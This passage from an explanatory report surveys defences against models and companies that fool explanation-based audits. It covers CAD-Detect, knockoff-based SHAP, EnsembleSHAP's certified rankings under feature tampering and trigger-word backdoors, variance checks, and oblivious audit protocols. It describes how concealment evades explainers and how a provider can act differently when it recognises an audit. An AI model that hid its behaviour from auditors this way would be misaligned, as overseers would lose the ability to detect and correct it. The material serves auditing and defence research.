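With the right threshold, the method catches every concealment and raises no false alarms. For LIME, however, that threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range the researchers found only after seeing the scores. The models in the test also followed very simple rules. A complicated but honest model might behave erratically far from real data and score above 0.12, so an auditor should train some honest models of the same kind and measure their scores before accusing anyone.

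A companion method, CAD-Defend, tries to recover the true explanation. It discards artificial records whose scores would be unusually low for real ones, generates replacements until it has enough, and computes the explanation from those. The researchers measured how well the resulting feature rankings correlated with the features the model really used. For LIME on COMPAS, concealment cut this correlation from 0.31 to as little as 0.10, and CAD-Defend restored it to 0.31. For SHAP on German Credit, it fell from 0.24 to 0.12 and recovered to 0.27. Even a perfect explanation would score below 1 on this measure, so the recovered scores are best compared with those for the model that hid nothing.

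An auditor can also score the explanations themselves. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests a measure called AXE on a replication of an earlier concealment attack. AXE always gave its highest score to the explanation that correctly ranked the protected feature first. The auditor would still need that explanation among the candidates.

CAD-Detect needs real records, which can be expensive to collect, but it doesn't need many. The scoring step hardly got worse with only 10% of the COMPAS data. The results stabilized with more than about 1,000 artificial records, though even that many queries may be costly. Carmichael and Scheirer also advise auditors to limit their query rate so that the company doesn't become suspicious.

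They assumed that the company didn't know which explainer the auditor would use or when the audit would happen, and they didn't test a company that hides its behaviour only occasionally. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, later used four datasets to build models that concealed a feature's influence without treating the explainer's queries differently, and CAD-Detect flagged none of them. A pass from CAD-Detect therefore rules out, at best, one way of cheating. A flag doesn't prove discrimination either, because a company might disguise its model to protect privacy or stop competitors from copying it.

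### Knockoff imputation

Blesch, Wright and Watson (2023), in *Unfooling SHAP and SAGE*, make the queries themselves realistic. Conditional Shapley values already do this in principle, but they require a way to fill in the unknown features for every possible subset of known ones. Blesch and colleagues use knockoffs instead. A knockoff $\tilde X$ is a synthetic copy of a record $X$ with the property that swapping any set of features between the two leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

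$$(X,\tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)}\overset{d}{=}(X,\tilde X)$$

A record that combines some original values with some knockoff values therefore follows the same distribution as real records. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a knockoff generator to real data.
2. Draw several knockoffs of the record to be explained.
3. For each subset of features, take the known values from the record and the unknown ones from a knockoff, then run the model.
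4. Apply the Shapley formula and average the results over the knockoffs.

The same knockoffs serve for every subset, which saves a lot of computation. They also make it harder for a company to hide its model's usual behaviour. If queries and real records follow the same distribution, any rule for recognising queries one at a time will pick out the same share of both. A company that makes its model's behaviour look innocent on 80% of the queries must therefore do the same for about 80% of real customers.

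Blesch and colleagues tested this on German Credit with a model that based its decisions on gender but concealed this. Standard SHAP gave the most importance to loan payments as a share of income. SHAP with ten knockoffs per record revealed the importance of gender in most of the 99 test cases.

They then tested a company that knew about the knockoffs and prepared its model for them. The explanations hid the model's use of gender only when it had stopped using gender for a large share of real customers. Blesch and colleagues conclude that only a fair model can pass. That is too strong for practical use, because their argument requires perfect knockoffs and a working generator only approximates them. The test with an informed company also covered just one dataset and one kind of concealment, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds might succeed.

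A second experiment, repeated 500 times, used simulated data with four features and 1,000 records. It tested SAGE, which applies Shapley values to a model's performance over a whole dataset. The model's use of the sensitive feature stayed hidden under standard filling when the correlation between features was 0.5 or higher, but knockoffs exposed it at every correlation tested. Standard filling is less of a problem when features are nearly independent, because the records it produces are then realistic.

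Knockoffs can make attributions much smaller because the generator uses the whole record, including features that the explainer is supposed to treat as unknown. For example, the filter that outputs only the packet count might receive a connection whose standardised packet and byte counts are both 2. With neither count known, the expected output should be the average, which is 0. But if the counts have a correlation of 0.9 and follow bell curves, even the least similar knockoffs possible have an average packet count of about 1.8. Packet count then gets an attribution of only about 0.2, compared with 2 under marginal filling. It still ranks above byte count, which gets 0, but an auditor who looks only for large attributions could miss it.

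The auditor also needs trustworthy data to fit the generator. If the company selects those records, it can influence the knockoffs.

### What the random-subspace proof guarantees

The March 2026 version of *EnsembleSHAP* offers a proof against explanation-preserving attacks, in which someone alters an input to change the prediction while keeping the explanation as it was. It applies to the voting classifiers mentioned earlier, known as random-subspace classifiers, which show a base model many random subsets of an input's features with the rest masked. With $d$ features in total, feature $i$ gets the score

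$$\alpha_i=\frac1d\Pr(\text{a subset votes for the chosen label}\mid\text{it contains feature }i)$$

Suppose an input has 100 features, each subset contains five, and 80% of the subsets vote for the correct one of two labels. To reverse the result, an attacker must change the votes of at least 30% of the subsets, and only subsets containing an altered feature can change their votes. If the attacker alters six features, only 27% of subsets contain one, so the label can't change. If the attacker alters seven, 31% do, and nearly all of those would have to switch. The altered features then rank high because most subsets containing them vote for the wrong label. Only about a quarter of the subsets containing a given unaltered feature also contain an altered one, so the unaltered feature's score can't rise as far.

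Given an unaltered input $x$, a limit of $T$ altered features and a list length $e$, the method calculates a number $D(x,T)$. If altering at most $T$ features, each by any amount, changes the label, at least $D(x,T)$ of the altered features must appear among the new $e$ highest-ranked features. Since the method estimates the votes from random samples, this formal guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, 99% by default in the text experiments.

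For images, the researchers treated each 14-by-14-pixel patch as a feature and listed the top 5%. The table gives the average share of altered patches guaranteed to be on the list.

| Dataset | One altered patch | Up to three | Up to five | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% | 70% |

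The guarantee requires 10,000 runs of the base model for each image, each with 95% of the patches masked. Certifying the result from those votes then takes only 0.24 to 0.35 seconds. The paper doesn't report the base model's accuracy on complete images, so the loss of accuracy is unknown, but 72% is low for CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks commonly exceed 95%. Attackers may also alter more features than these tests allowed. In the paper's text experiments, one attack changed an average of 14 words in the film reviews and fooled the classifier 56% of the time.

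The proof doesn't depend on how the base model was trained, so it also covers a model with a hidden trigger, provided the trigger replaces at most $T$ features and a trusted party draws the subsets and counts the votes. In tests on attacks that inserted a trigger word three times but weren't designed to hide it from the explanation, the five highest-ranked words included 89% to 98% of the trigger words.

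The guarantee can't help an auditor who worries that a model uses gender to judge every ordinary applicant, because those applications contain no altered features to find. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the company's model isn't a random-subspace classifier.

### Random variation as cover

Hwang and colleagues found that attributions vary between runs even when no one manipulates them, and a company can exploit this without changing its model. Suppose gender drops out of the top three features in 10% of runs. A company that runs the explainer 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such explanation and can submit only that one. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the same risk for counterfactuals, where one decision may have many valid explanations.

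If the auditor runs the explainer, the variation might instead help to expose a manipulated model. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI* (2026), explain each case 20 times and reduce every explanation to one number. They rank the features by the size of their attributions, reveal them to the model in that order, and add up the squared gaps between the model's output and its full prediction:

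$$V=\sum_{m=1}^{d}\bigl[f(x)-v(\text{top }m\text{ features})\bigr]^2$$

In the report's first two-feature filter, the full output is 0.9. Revealing TTL first gives an output of 0.5, so $V$ is $0.4^2=0.16$. Revealing packet count first gives 0.3, so $V$ is $0.6^2=0.36$. If the ranking flips in half the runs, the variance of $V$ is about 0.01. The method flags a case when the variance exceeds a threshold.

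The researchers compared this with checking whether the sensitive feature was among the top three. The table shows the share of manipulated cases each method caught.

| Dataset and explainer | Sensitive feature in top three | Variance over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 15% | 97% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 71% | 98% |
| German Credit, LIME | 2% | 100% |
| German Credit, SHAP | 26% | 84% |

The paper reports no false positive rate, so we can't tell from these figures how useful the method is. Manipulated models had a higher average variance than honest ones on both datasets. But the researchers set the threshold using part of the same test data, and an auditor wouldn't normally have manipulated and honest versions of the company's model to learn from. They also didn't test a company that tried to keep the variance low.

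Repeated runs are better suited to checking a specific number. Suppose the auditor's 20 runs give gender an average attribution of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the company reported −0.01. The reported value is 4.5 standard deviations from the average, so chance is an unlikely explanation if both used the same settings. But if all 20 runs used background rows chosen by the company, they could agree on −0.01 and still be misleading, because more runs reduce random error but not bias that the runs share.

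### Hiding which answers count

A company can also behave differently when it recognises an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta reportedly tracked the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scams, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up.

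Under the protocol, the company labels a large set of records before the auditor secretly selects some of them. Private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique, lets the auditor read the labels for those records without revealing which ones it selected, and a cryptographic commitment can stop the company from changing its labels afterwards. Each lookup takes between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on database size.

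The protocol tests whether two groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates and doesn't compute attributions. In an ordinary audit of 400 records, split evenly between the groups, a company could hide an excess gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. Suppose the company instead has to label 2,000 agreed records, from which the auditor secretly draws the 400. By the paper's formula, changing about 220 answers would be enough to pass 95% of the time, if the permitted gap is wide enough to allow it. Five records whose answers the auditor already knew would expose these changes 37% of the time, compared with 2% for the two changes in the ordinary audit.

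The formula gives a sufficient number of changes, but fewer could work. A company willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could change about 10 answers in 2,000, and the chance of exposure would stay at 2%. The protocol therefore mainly deters companies that want to be nearly certain of passing.

An auditor could try to hide SHAP's queries in the same way, but the company could still recognise any that didn't resemble the other records. This approach would therefore also need realistic substitutes such as knockoffs.

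### What each defence requires

None of these defences requires access to the model's parameters, but they differ in what else the auditor needs and in whether anyone has tested them against an owner who knows about them.

| Defence | Data the auditor needs | Queries and cooperation | Tested against an owner who knew of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend | Real records collected independently | Over 1,000 artificial records for a steady result | Kumar and Kasyap evaded CAD-Detect |
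| Knockoff imputation | Real records to fit the generator | One query per feature subset and knockoff for exact values | Yes, on one dataset |
| *EnsembleSHAP* | The input to be explained | 1,000 to 10,000 votes per input from a random-subspace classifier | The proof covers any change to a limited number of features, but not unfair treatment of ordinary inputs |
| Variance over repeated runs | Background data, and manipulated examples to set the threshold | 20 explanations per case | No |
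| Hidden audit records | A large set of records, some with known answers | The company must label them all and follow the protocol | The analysis assumes an informed owner, but one seeking near-certain success |
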